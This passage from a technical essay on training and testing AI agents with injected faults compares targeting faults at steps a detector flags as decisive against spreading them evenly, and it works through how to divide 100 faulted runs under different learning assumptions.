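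No published trial appears to compare an agent trained on faults placed by criticality with one trained on randomly placed faults, though the field moves fast and one could easily have gone unnoticed. Such a trial is technically feasible. Kraishan runs the benchmark's tools directly, which makes it possible to put a fault at any chosen step and nowhere else.

A fair trial would need at least three agents. One would train with faults at the two highest-scoring steps of each task, another with faults spread over all 20 steps, and a third with faults at two random steps per task, as in the shuffled control. Without the third, a difference between the first two could come from either the choice of steps or the concentration of faults. All three should then be tested with faults at steps where none of them had faults in training, to show whether they have learned to handle faults in general or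 only at the steps where they trained on them.

### Dividing up a hundred faulted runs

Until someone runs that trial, a developer has to decide how far to trust a detector. Suppose the developer can do 100 faulted runs, each with one fault, on a task with 20 steps, two of which are decisive. The detector flags one decisive step, misses the other, and wrongly flags a step that isn't decisive.

| Placement | Runs at the decisive step it found | Runs at the decisive step it missed | Useful runs |
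|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all steps | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only at the flagged steps | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% spread evenly, 70% at the flagged steps | 36.5 | 1.5 | 38 |

In the mixed plan, the 30 evenly spread runs put an average of 1.5 faults at each step, and the other 70 add 35 at each flagged step. If $u$ is the share of runs spread evenly, the number of useful runs is $50 - 40u$. Spreading 10 more of the 100 runs evenly reduces the number of useful runs by 4 and adds an average of half a run at the missed step.

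By this count, pure targeting is best whenever the detector is better than chance. Flagging two steps at random would give 10 useful runs on average, the same as even placement, but about 81 percent of the time neither step would be decisive and all 100 runs would be wasted. If the real detector gets both steps wrong, pure targeting yields no useful runs, the mixed plan yields 3 and even placement yields 10. If it gets both right, pure targeting yields 100, the mixed plan 73 and even placement 10.

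For training, though, counting useful runs overstates the detector's value, because the agent probably learns much less from the fiftieth fault at one step than from the first. Suppose that after $n$ runs at a decisive step, the agent has learned a share $n/(n+5)$ of what it can learn there, so that it learns half from five runs. Even placement then scores 1.00 out of a possible 2, pure targeting scores 0.91 and the mixed plan scores 1.11. The best result, about 1.20, comes from spreading roughly two-thirds of the runs evenly. The exact share depends on the assumed learning curve, and it should be larger if the benefit of repetition fades faster.

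Repetition is worth more in testing, and an average of 1.5 runs at the missed step is far too few to measure a fault's effect. Those runs may still produce an unexpected failure, which would be a reason to add the step to the flagged list and test it with more runs. The evenly spread runs also show how often faults do harm at steps the detector did not flag, which the targeted runs cannot show.

During training, the developer can periodically rescore the steps with the current agent, move the targeted share of faults to the steps on the new list, and keep the rest spread out. If decisive steps shift as they did in ALFWorld, a developer using an old list would keep placing faults at early steps that the agent has already learned to handle.
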